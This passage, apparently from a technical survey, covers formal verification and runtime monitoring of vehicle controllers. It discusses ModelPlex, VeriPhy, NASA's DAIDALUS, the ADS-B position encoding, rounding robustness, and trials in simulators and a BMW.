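The checks took one to two minutes for a wheeled robot and about 36 minutes for a quadcopter in three dimensions. In one test, a commercial vision-language model planned the robot's paths. Only 8 of 50 runs were safe when the robot followed those paths without the library, whereas every run from the library's certified starting region is guaranteed to be safe. In another test, a million random simulations of a quadcopter produced only seven collisions with an obstacle, while the checker detected the danger directly.

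The guarantee covers the paths in the library, but the large planner remains unverified. It also requires the obstacles to be known and stationary. If they move, software can test the stored paths against the new layout in about 0.12 seconds, but the result applies only to the layout at that moment. The method suits a robot in a room much better than a car in traffic, where a proof would also have to assume limits on what other drivers do.

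Daggitt and colleagues' Vehicle tool links a solver's answer about a network to a proof about the whole system. It takes a single statement of what the network must do, in ordinary units such as metres, and translates it into a problem for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and into an assumption that the proof assistant Agda can use. Their example is a small network that steers a car in a crosswind. The car never leaves the road if the wind never changes by more than a set amount per step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m. The network has only three layers and two inputs, both position readings, so it doesn't have to recognise the road or anything on it.

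## From a proved model to running code

The theorems about cars, ACAS X advisories and neural networks concern hybrid systems, which are mathematical models. A real car runs a compiled program that reads imperfect sensors, calculates with limited precision and commands brakes that may not respond exactly as the equations assume. A safety proof covers the real car only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) acknowledges. The program and the model can differ in five places.

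| Where the program can depart from the model | What addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor values: the measured distance differs from the true one | An error bound in the proof and in the monitor | The bound may be wrong, or the sensor may miss an obstacle altogether |
| Timing: the controller's next turn comes later than T | A clock check in every cycle, and code with predictable running time | The check finds a late cycle only after the delay |
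| Rounding: the processor keeps a limited number of digits | Interval arithmetic, or a proved bound on the rounding error | The envelope itself may not tolerate any error |
| Translation: the C or machine code computes something else | A verified compiler, a proof about the C code, or tests against the formal model | Hand-written drivers for sensors and motors, and inputs nobody tested |
| Physical world: brakes, roads and other vehicles do not follow the equations | A runtime monitor that compares measurements with the model | The alarm may come too late for any safe response |

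A delayed decision can cause a crash even when the car's rule is correct and its brakes work as designed. Suppose the braking car is 36.0 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so that the test for accelerating just passes, but the computer is busy and makes its next decision after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1. By then the car is moving at 20.6 m/s with 29.9 m left, and it needs 35.4 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

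### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

While a vehicle is operating, a runtime monitor checks whether the vehicle's behaviour still fits the proved model. A monitor written by hand might contain mistakes, so ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives the monitor from the model and proves that the two agree.

Let x stand for all the values before the controller acts (distance, speed, acceleration, clock) and x⁺ for the values after it. The monitor has to determine whether the proved model could have gone from x to x⁺. In dL this is a claim that at least one run exists, so it uses the second operator, ⟨α⟩:

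⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩(x = x⁺).

A moving car cannot evaluate this formula because it contains a loop and a differential equation. ModelPlex replaces it with a series of simpler formulas, each of which implies the one before. The monitor runs in every round of the loop, so the formula needs to cover only one round. The software also has to check a decision before the car moves, so ModelPlex drops the motion and keeps only the condition Q under which motion may begin. That leaves ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q).

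The axioms of dL then remove the rest of the program. A choice between two actions becomes "or", a test becomes a condition that must hold, and an assignment such as a := −B becomes the equation a⁺ = −B. Applied to the braking rule, where Q is v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T, these steps give

(a⁺ = −B ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0) ∨ (d ≥ G ∧ a⁺ = A)) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0.

Only comparisons of numbers are left. The three alternatives in the first bracket correspond to the model's three options. Standing still and accelerating keep their tests, and braking has none. The remaining terms require the controller to reset its clock and leave the measured distance and speed unchanged.

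Suppose a planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car is moving at 20 m/s with 35 m to go. The safe gap G is 36.0 m, so the third alternative fails, and the other two fail as well. A fallback controller, a simple proved controller that takes over after a violation, then brakes at 6 m/s², and the car stops with 1.7 m to spare. The monitor always accepts braking, and it would have accepted the planner's proposal at 40 m.

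But it would also reject a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² at 40 m, because the model allows only −B, 0 and A. A better model lets the controller choose any acceleration between −B and A when d ≥ G. The proof still works because a gentler acceleration uses less of the margin. The third alternative then becomes d ≥ G ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A. It is therefore better to write the model as permissively as the proof allows.

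Like ModelPlex, the older Simplex monitors from the 1990s let a simple controller stand by for a complicated one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex monitors differ in that they come from the verified model, carry a proof of correctness, and check the physical behaviour as well as the control decisions.

### What an alarm means

The formula above is a controller monitor. When it evaluates to false, the planner's proposed action is outside the control envelope, though it may well be harmless. The fallback controller replaces the action before the vehicle carries it out, so the theorem continues to apply.

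ModelPlex also derives a plant monitor, which compares successive sensor readings with the model's physics ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the thing being controlled). The differential equation predicts one distance and speed for each moment, and real sensors never match them exactly, so the monitor checks only the looser condition that the safety proof used. For the braking car, that condition is t⁺ ≤ T, v⁺ ≥ 0 and (v⁺)² ≤ 2Bd⁺, which means the controller is on time and the car can still stop.

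On the wet road from the earlier example, the car has 36.0 m left when it accelerates for one cycle and then brakes, but the tyres deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6. After a tenth of a second of braking, it is moving at 19.8 m/s with 32.0 m left. Under the model, the car needs 32.7 m to stop from that speed, so the plant monitor raises an alarm almost at once. By then the car needs 49 m to stop on the wet surface, 17 m more than it has, so the alarm comes too late for it to stop in time.

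If the same car brakes from 100 m away, the monitor raises no alarm, even though the deceleration is just as far from the modelled value. The monitor checks only whether the car can still stop in the remaining distance under the model's assumptions, and it can. The absence of an alarm therefore shows that the car has stayed inside the proved region so far, but not that the model is true or that the next moment will be safe.

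An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, because a slippery road, a jump in the distance sensor, an obstacle that has started to move and a late control cycle can all produce the same violation. Sensor noise alone could trigger many alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to vehicles whose sensors measure the true state only approximately.

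### VeriPhy

A monitor formula in dL is written over the real numbers and has to be translated into machine code. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents an automatic pipeline that does this and extends the safety proof to the machine code. Its inputs are a model proved in KeYmaera X and an unverified controller.

The example used for VeriPhy is a small robot that sets its speed directly. It chooses a speed at least once every ε seconds. If the distance d to the obstacle is at least εV, where V is the robot's top speed, it may choose any speed up to V. Otherwise it has to stop. VeriPhy wraps the unverified controller in a program called a sandbox, which repeats the following steps.

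1. Ask the unverified controller for a decision.
2. Evaluate the controller monitor. If the decision fails, replace it with a stop.
3. Send the decision to the motors.
4. Read the sensors and evaluate the plant monitor. If it fails, leave the loop and report a violation.

KeYmaera X proves that every run of this sandbox is safe, however faulty the controller is. The guarantee ends when the plant monitor's check fails, because no fallback can be sure to work once the physical assumptions are false. The program then returns to the user's own code, which can try to limit the damage.

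The next step replaces real numbers with integers that a small processor can handle. VeriPhy represents each quantity by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. When it adds quantities, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and a result too large for 32 bits becomes infinity. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the braking car's distance lies between 35.9 and 36.1 m and the safe gap is 36.0 m, the test d ≥ G is unknown, and the sandbox treats this as a failure and uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval version accepts a decision, the real-number version would accept it too.

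Finally, VeriPhy expresses the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof. That proof establishes that the machine code, for ARM or x64 processors, does what the CakeML program does. In another proof assistant, HOL4, the team proved that the CakeML program follows the sandbox. If the user eventually stops the loop, a run can end in four ways:

- the program never starts, because the initial conditions are false;
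- it runs until the user stops it, and the state is safe;
- it leaves the loop at the first plant violation;
- it runs out of memory.

To make the last outcome unlikely and the timing predictable, the program clears unused memory after every cycle.

### The robot trial and what it left open

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on a GoPiGo3, a hobby robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer, with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. A control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor driver was written in Python. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s.

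One of the two unverified controllers was sound, and the other was deliberately made to jump to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor caught the fault, the fallback engaged about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

The trial shows what the team set out to test, that the machine code is fast enough and that the monitors don't stop the robot all the time. In simulation they also tried large sensor errors and a malicious obstacle that drives at the robot, and the plant monitor detected both. Bohrer and colleagues write that stopping then kept the robot safe, although the caption to their plot of these runs describes collisions caused by the environment. The theorem does not guarantee safety in these cases.

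Some of the remaining assumptions do not hold for the physical robot. The machine-code theorem treats every sensor reading as exact, although the interval arithmetic could in principle represent uncertainty. The laser sensor can be off by up to 3 cm, so the team added a margin of about that size by hand. The sensor also detects only about 94 percent of obstacles, and neither monitor can react to an obstacle that is missing from its input. The model assumes the robot stops instantly, but the real one rolls on for about 2.5 cm, which the team subtracted from the measured distance.

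The user writes the functions that read the sensors and drive the motors, and the proof assumes they are correct. VeriPhy's specification of these functions takes about 150 lines of HOL4, but there is no proof that any given driver satisfies it. The trial robot used distances in micrometres, and if a driver returned a number ten times too large, an obstacle 5 cm away would appear to be half a metre away and every monitor check would still pass.

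The pipeline also produced sandboxes for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, like the braking car, but the team drove only the slow robot. An earlier toolchain, High-Assurance SPIRAL, also translates ModelPlex monitors into fast machine code. According to Bohrer and colleagues, its verification covers neither the conversion from real numbers to machine arithmetic nor the compilation.

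### Detect and avoid at NASA

The formal methods group at NASA's Langley Research Center has usually used a less laborious method. Its researchers prove an algorithm correct in PVS, write the program by hand to mirror it, and then run both on the same inputs. The best-known product is DAIDALUS, a library that helps the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft stay "well clear" of other traffic, meaning farther away than a collision-avoidance system would require.

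*DAIDALUS* (Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, 2015) defines "well clear" with formulas close to those in TCAS II. By default, two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 ft vertically and one of two horizontal conditions holds. Either they are within 4,000 ft of each other, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 ft and a quantity called modified tau is 35 seconds or less. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, a distance r apart and closing at speed c, modified tau is (r² − 4,000²)/(rc). At a closing speed of 400 ft/s, it reaches 35 seconds when they are about 15,100 ft apart, about 38 seconds before they would meet.

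The software projects the drone's possible turns, speed changes and climbs, and marks those that would lead to a loss of well-clear status within a set time. The pilot sees them as coloured bands around the current heading. If no manoeuvre avoids the loss, or if it has already happened, the bands show how to recover soonest. One of the PVS theorems states that the algorithm marks a turn as a conflict exactly when making it would cause a loss of well-clear status within the set time. As in the first ACAS X proofs, the other aircraft are assumed to fly straight at constant speed.

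The PVS theorem is about the algorithm, but the drone runs a Java or C++ implementation of it. To compare the two, the team used 95 difficult encounters designed by the US Air Force, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, each with about 180 time steps. Rounding makes the edges of the bands differ slightly, so the team picked 400 random points in each band and counted a mismatch if more than 1 percent of them disagreed. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the time steps had a mismatch.

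This is good evidence that the program follows the algorithm in encounters like those 95. It is still testing, with the limits that testing has: a coding error that matters only in some other geometry would go unnoticed, as would one that affects three points in 400. A dissertation by Ferreira addresses the rounding part of the gap. It notes that the PVS proofs assume real numbers, and it applies a technique that derives a provably correct floating-point program from the real-number specification. (Floating point is the usual way in which computers store fractions, with a fixed number of significant digits.)

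According to NASA, the DAIDALUS code is part of Appendix G of DO-365, the US standard for detect-and-avoid equipment.

### A position error of 360 nautical miles

The proofs about DAIDALUS assume that the latitude and longitude it receives for every nearby aircraft are correct. One source of these positions is ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their own position and velocity by radio. After pilots and manufacturers reported that decoded positions were sometimes wrong, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues used PVS to check whether the encoding itself was at fault in *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2017).

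An ADS-B message has only 17 bits each for latitude and longitude. Spread over the whole globe, 17 bits would give a precision worse than 300 m. The encoding therefore divides the globe into zones about 360 nautical miles across, and each zone into 2¹⁷ bins about 5 m across. The message contains the bin number but not the zone, much as a minute hand shows the minutes but not the hour.

The receiver has to work out the zone. If it already has a reference position near the aircraft, it picks the matching bin closest to that reference. The published standard required the aircraft and the reference to be less than half a zone apart. This seems sufficient because a stretch one zone long contains each bin number only once.

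In the counterexample, the aircraft is at latitude 5.99999997765° and the reference is at 2.99999998882°. Latitude zones are 6° tall for this kind of message, and the two positions are less than 3° apart, so the requirement holds. The encoder rounds the aircraft's position to the centre of the nearest bin, which is bin 0 of the next zone up, at exactly 6°. The receiver then picks the bin 0 nearest to the reference, which is the one at 0°, closer by about 0.00000002°. The decoded position is therefore off by a whole zone, or about 360 nautical miles.

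The requirement was wrong even without any rounding error, because it compared the aircraft's true position with the reference, whereas the decoder uses the centre of the bin. Shortening the permitted distance by half a bin, about 2.5 m out of 180 nautical miles, fixes the error. Dutle and colleagues proved that, with this change, the decoded position is always within half a bin of the true one.

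A receiver without a reference needs two messages of different types, one based on 60 latitude zones and the other on 59, and it finds the zone from the mismatch between the two grids. The aircraft must not move more than about 3 nautical miles between the messages, which the standard enforced with a ten-second limit and an assumption about speed. The proof showed that this distance was also slightly too large, by up to one bin, and the resulting error is again a whole zone.

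Dutle and colleagues suggested a different rule that uses three alternating messages. The bin numbers in the first and third must differ by less than 1,000, and the aircraft must not have travelled more than half a zone between them. The rule allows longer waits for slow aircraft and also works for very fast ones.

These counterexamples probably explain few of the reported errors, and arithmetic is a more likely cause. A receiver normally uses the aircraft's last known position as its reference, which is much less than 180 nautical miles away. An aircraft would have to fly at more than 1,000 knots to cover 3 nautical miles in ten seconds.

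### Making the arithmetic exact

The encoding relies on rounding down to a whole number, which turns tiny errors into large ones. If a calculation should give 1 but gives 0.999999, rounding down gives 0. When Dutle and colleagues ran the standard's formulas in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, 162 of 232 test encodings came out wrong, as did 46 of 116 decodings with a reference position and 28 of 116 without one. For an aircraft at latitude −77.368° and longitude 180°, a plain single-precision program gives a position about 1,500 nautical miles from the true one.

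Double precision, with about 16 digits, greatly reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. The standard's encoding formula was still off by one bin for 27,259 of the 2³² latitudes that a common 32-bit position format can express.

Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2018), rewrote the formulas to remove the problem. Let X be the latitude as a whole number in that 32-bit format, where one unit is 360/2³² degrees. For northern latitudes and the 60-zone grid, the new encoding is

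⌊(60X + 2¹⁴)/2¹⁵⌋ − 2¹⁷ · ⌊(60X + 2¹⁴)/2³²⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The sum is a whole number far below 2⁵³, up to which double precision represents every whole number exactly. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so it adds no error either. For the aircraft in the counterexample, X is 71,582,788 and the formula gives 2¹⁷ − 2¹⁷ = 0, the correct bin.

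The first half of the proof, done in PVS, shows that the new formulas equal the standard's formulas over the real numbers. The second half shows that the C program matches the new formulas. It uses Frama-C, a tool that checks C programs against annotations in the code, with two automatic provers, Gappa and Alt-Ergo. The encoding has no rounding error. The decoding's rounding error stays below half a bin, which the accuracy requirement allows.

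Dutle, Moscato and colleagues extended the proofs to all four types of position message in *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2021), and added a version that uses only 32-bit whole numbers. Both C programs became reference implementations in the international standard ED-102B/DO-260C, according to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*. The theorems cover the C source code, so the compiler still has to be trusted. They also take the position in the aircraft's memory as given, so the software will correctly encode a wrong satellite fix. A new reference implementation does not by itself change the receivers already in service.

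### Rounding as an opponent

The ADS-B functions are short enough that their arithmetic can be made nearly exact, but a neural network performs thousands of multiplications, and rounding errors are unavoidable. VerSAILLE, the method that checks a network against a proved control envelope, assumes the network's arithmetic is exact. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) remove that assumption in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

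The robustness of a control envelope can be described as a game between two players. Demon chooses a control action from the envelope. Angel then disturbs that action by any amount up to a fixed bound, and also controls the environment. The names come from the logic of hybrid games and are somewhat confusing, since Demon is the player who protects the vehicle. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the vehicle safe. The disturbance may represent rounding, an imprecise motor, a sensor error, or several of these together.

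Some envelopes that are safe in exact arithmetic become unsafe with even a small error in the control value. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall may choose any forward speed v with p − Tv ≥ 0. At the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and any positive error in speed pushes the robot into the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the errors add up. If the robot stops 1 cm from the wall but an error moves it forward at 1 mm/s, it reaches the wall in ten seconds. If the robot may also reverse, it can choose a speed with p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error. Teuber and colleagues prove that this envelope is robust as long as δ is at most half the top speed.

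A parked robot with its brakes on does not creep, but the method found the same weakness in a cruise-control envelope that had already been proved safe in dL and had served as the specification for a network. The envelope counted a situation as safe if braking at the maximum rate −B would just avoid a crash, so it relied on the car achieving exactly −B. The team revised the envelope and proved the new one safe and robust.

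The braking rule has the same weakness and can be fixed in a similar way. If the car commands 6 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² of acceleration, and either may be off by 0.1 m/s², the rule should use 5.9 m/s² for braking and 2.1 m/s² for acceleration. This increases the safe gap at 20 m/s from 36.0 m to 36.6 m.

Once an envelope is robust, the network check includes the disturbance as an extra unknown. For the cruise-control network, which has 256 neurons and more than 12,000 coefficients, this raised the checking time from about 2 minutes to 9. The VerticalCAS networks for "Do Not Climb" and "Do Not Descend", the two that had passed the exact check, also passed when the check allowed for small errors, in 27 and 19 minutes.

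When a neural network picks one of several advisories, even a tiny error can change the choice near the boundary between two of them. The check can succeed only if both advisories are safe wherever such a change is possible.

A tool called Daisy then chooses how many bits each number needs to keep the rounding error below the proved bound. For the robot example, with an allowed error of 0.25 in the speed, 17 bits or fewer were enough, and the program took 30 processor cycles instead of 68. The gains for the larger networks were slight. Their coefficients needed nearly the full 32 bits for cruise control, and the VerticalCAS networks needed up to 42. The cycle counts come from the hardware compiler, and the team did not run the networks in a vehicle.

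The robustness condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an envelope that fails it may still be robust. But if the proved region is also the set of permitted starting situations, as in many dL proofs, an envelope that fails the condition is not robust.

### The trusted base

All these guarantees depend on the programs that check the proofs. According to KeYmaera X's project page, the prover's core is 2,000 lines of code, excluding proof search, the user interface and the ModelPlex derivations.

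That number also excludes a much larger program, which decides claims about real numbers. Nearly every proof in dL ends in such a claim, for example that the acceleration test implies the stopping condition for all speeds and distances. Algorithms can decide these claims by quantifier elimination, but they are too complicated to fit in a short core. Logical Systems Lab's *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* lists real quantifier elimination among the soundness-critical parts of the kernel. In the work of Teuber and colleagues, KeYmaera X passed these claims to Mathematica, a large commercial program. If Mathematica wrongly reports that a formula is true, KeYmaera X accepts a false theorem.

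Some solvers produce, along with their answer, a proof that a small checker could verify. Bohrer and colleagues decided against them because nobody has made them fast enough for problems of this size. VeriPhy therefore rechecks everything in a KeYmaera X proof except the arithmetic.

The rest of the core has had closer scrutiny. KeYmaera X is the third prover in its family, and Mitsch and Platzer note in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* that the three share a core logic but no code. A programming mistake in one would therefore not carry over to the others, but a mistake in the logic could affect all three. The formalisations of dL in Isabelle and Coq check the logic by proving its axioms and rules sound from the definition of what a hybrid program does.

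A proof about the logic doesn't cover the Scala code that implements it, where someone could have mistyped an axiom. VeriPhy closes this gap for its own proofs. KeYmaera X exports each proof as a long list of steps, and a separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle, rechecks them. Proving the checker correct added about 7,000 lines to an existing 15,000. The checker handled proofs of around 200,000 steps and took 6.5 seconds on the robot example.

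Except for the arithmetic, a false theorem now has to get past both KeYmaera X and Isabelle. However, the team translated the checker's definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand, and the program that reads the exported proof is unverified, though it is short and the checker prints the theorem it has accepted so that a person can check it. The pipeline's trusted base, which includes the cores of Isabelle and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), is larger than that of KeYmaera X alone. VeriPhy also assumes that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory.

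Bohrer and colleagues report no soundness error in the KeYmaera X core. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because their checker covers the features that their own proofs use and would have missed an error in the arithmetic. PVS users have another option in Plaidypvs, which the Langley group built and NASA describes as a formal embedding of dL in PVS. It lets them reason about hybrid systems in the same prover that checked DAIDALUS and the ADS-B encoding.

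## Trials of proved models in simulators and vehicles

A safety proof does not show how often its assumptions are true. Researchers can measure this for particular conditions by running an actual controller beside the proved model. They record whether the controller and its surroundings stay within the model, and compare the vehicle's behavior with the theorem's prediction. VeriPhy's test on a slow robot was a small trial of this kind. Larger trials have used a complete self-driving software package, a neural network on a simulated highway, a BMW, and the collision-avoidance logic for airliners.

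### Following waypoints in Autoware

Autoware is an open-source software platform for self-driving cars. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. The proved property is that the car follows the path, which doesn't cover obstacles. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

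The path is a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. The model, adapted from one for ground robots, allows the controller any steering and any acceleration within limits. Ishii proved two theorems about it in KeYmaera X. First, the car stays in a narrow band around the arc leading to its waypoint, and if it comes within a distance ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range. Second, a car moving towards a waypoint ahead of it can always reach the waypoint at the right speed through some sequence of control actions.

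The tolerance ε determines how strict the monitor is. Suppose the waypoint is 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left, so the exact arc to it has a radius of 50.5 m. With ε = 0.2 m, the monitor accepts any steering that gives a radius between about 42 and 63 m. With ε = 0.05 m, it accepts only radii from 48 to 53 m.

Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach, and applied it offline to logs of finished drives, so it could not intervene. The drives covered 163 tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, each requiring the car to start from a standstill, drive to a goal and stop there. Every task ran in both a lightweight simulator that comes with Autoware and AWSIM, which uses a game engine's physics. Seven tasks in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control had failed.

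Ishii divided each log into overlapping windows. A new window starts every 50 control steps and ends when the car reaches or passes the waypoint it was heading for at the window's start. The results below use tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s and come from more than 2,600 windows in the lightweight simulator and about 2,000 in AWSIM.

| What happened in the window | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
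| Monitor satisfied, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Monitor satisfied, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Monitor violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Window began outside the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Of the windows that began within the model's assumptions, about 93 percent in the lightweight simulator and 87 percent in AWSIM stayed within them to the end. Most violations occurred when the vehicle missed the waypoint, so the monitor raised few false alarms. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, the share of windows that satisfied the monitor and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9 percent in the lightweight simulator and 43.7 percent in AWSIM.

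The zeros in the second row are the most encouraging result. The second theorem guarantees only that the car can reach the waypoint, so a controller could satisfy every condition and still stop short. The zeros are therefore evidence about Autoware's own controller, beyond what the theorem proves. However, Ishii excluded windows whose logs ended before the car reached its waypoint, which weakens this evidence because a car that stopped short would probably have produced such a window. The windows also overlap, so 2,000 of them amount to far fewer independent tests.

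The trial also showed that one of the assumptions did not always hold. The controller is supposed to limit its acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but some commands in the logs were larger. Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to allow for most of these, but some reached 2.5 m/s².

The missing logs may also make the results look better than they are, because the AWSIM tasks tended to fail on sharp curves, where the model would be expected to fit worst. The error messages from the failed tasks mention sensor data and planned paths, but Ishii could not establish the cause.

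Earlier trials of the same family of models used simpler vehicles. According to Ishii, Bohrer and colleagues monitored the original waypoint model in 2019 with a basic simulated vehicle, and Lin and colleagues built a safety filter on that model in 2022 and tried the filter in a racing simulator. Mitsch and colleagues had also run a monitoring experiment for their obstacle-avoidance proofs.

### A neural network on a simulated highway

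For the ABZ 2025 conference challenge, the organisers supplied a written specification of highway driving and a simulator, highway-env, in which a neural network drives one car among several. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer proved that two cars in a single lane never collide, however long the journey, if the controlled car obeys a control envelope. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The controlled car decides at least every T seconds, and its brakes may deliver less than full force, down to a guaranteed minimum.

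The controlled car may be behind or ahead of the other car. If it is ahead, the other car could hit it from behind, and the safe response is to accelerate. To an observer moving at the speed limit, both cars seem to travel backwards, and a car that accelerates to the limit seems to brake to a stop. The team could therefore reuse the stopping-distance argument with the roles reversed. The neural network experiments cover only the case where the controlled car is behind.

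The simulator turned out not to match the specification.

| | Specification | highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" command | The car slows down | The car's target speed drops by one step, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 gets a target of 15 and speeds up |
| Brakes of the controlled car | May deliver less than full force | Always deliver full force |
| Car ahead | May brake as hard as it can at any time | Follows a model designed for studying congestion and very rarely brakes hard |
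| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in short time steps |

The team changed a setting so that the network would command acceleration directly, then trained a new one. The new network drove 1,000 simulated runs in ordinary traffic without a crash. The team then checked it against the proved envelope with the VerSAILLE method. After 3.6 hours, the check had found 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

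By the statistical method that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, 1,000 runs without a crash give 95 percent confidence that the crash rate is below 0.3 percent. But this bound applies only to the starting positions and traffic that the highway-env simulator generates, which the team suspects are a small part of the possible range. Emergency stops were rare in the network's training, and it had not learned to allow for them.

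The team next ran the network with two kinds of protection. A monitor replaced any action outside the envelope with braking. A shield instead chose the action within the envelope that the network rated highest. The reward below is the score the network learned to maximise, averaged over 1,000 runs that began when the car could still avoid a crash.

| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
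|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Car ahead makes an emergency stop | Reward 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of runs | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, the network did not crash even without the monitor, so adding the monitor only reduced reward, by about 5 percent. Its interventions were unnecessary only in hindsight, because the proof has to allow for the car ahead braking hard at any moment. The shield did not reduce reward, perhaps because it could keep a steady speed where the monitor would brake.

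The absence of crashes does not strictly follow from the theorem, because the simulator did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The shield is meant to work only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. The team therefore dropped most of the condition and checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They still had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit.

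A second, smaller network was trained in simulated traffic with much more sudden braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops, but the check found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. These led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. In 181 of the ordinary cases and 40 of the emergency-stop cases, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, although the theorem rules this out.

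*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* traces these impossible crashes to the simulator's time steps. If a simulator moves cars in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, a car braking from 20 m/s travels 1 m too far before it stops. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error is 10 cm. The extra distance can be enough to cause a simulated collision. These collisions disappeared with finer steps, but in almost all cases the crash caused by the network itself remained.

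The team concludes that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They assumed the written specification was correct, but acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the error is sometimes in the model.

### Online verification in a BMW

The 2025 and 2026 studies both used only simulation. The trials on a full-size car use a related method, online verification, in which the car's computer checks each planned movement just before carrying it out. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) describes a later version that ran on a BMW 7-series.

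The method begins with a path from any planner, including a neural network. A prediction program computes every place that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. The software then looks for the last moment along the path when the car could still avoid all those places, either by braking or by moving into the next lane. From that point it plans an emergency manoeuvre, the "fail-safe trajectory", which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The car follows the planner's path only if the software finds such a manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

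The safety argument is an induction. A car that is standing still is safe, and a car with a valid emergency manoeuvre either finds a new one in the next cycle or still has the old one. Pek and Althoff sketch this proof on paper. No proof assistant has checked the whole system, but the safe following distance comes from formulas that Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle.

The software can intervene later when the car is able to swerve. At 13.9 m/s, with the limits used in the trial, it can wait until the car is about 17 m from a stationary obstacle if the next lane is free, compared with about 28 m if it is not.

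The team ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW, and it stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The BMW drove at about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another, a car cut in from the next lane and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian stepped into the lane and the BMW changed lanes. Checking a plan took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three examples.

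These results show that a real car can drive the emergency manoeuvres and that the check is fast enough. They are weaker evidence about perception. The method assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The trial did not test this for the two most dangerous road users, because the car that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movement.

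The trial also assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, so a running child could leave the predicted area.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied the same idea to critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The verified car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. They call the guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, the transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker pointed out that the method ensures collision-free travel only in "certain specified road and traffic environments".

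### How often the software would intervene

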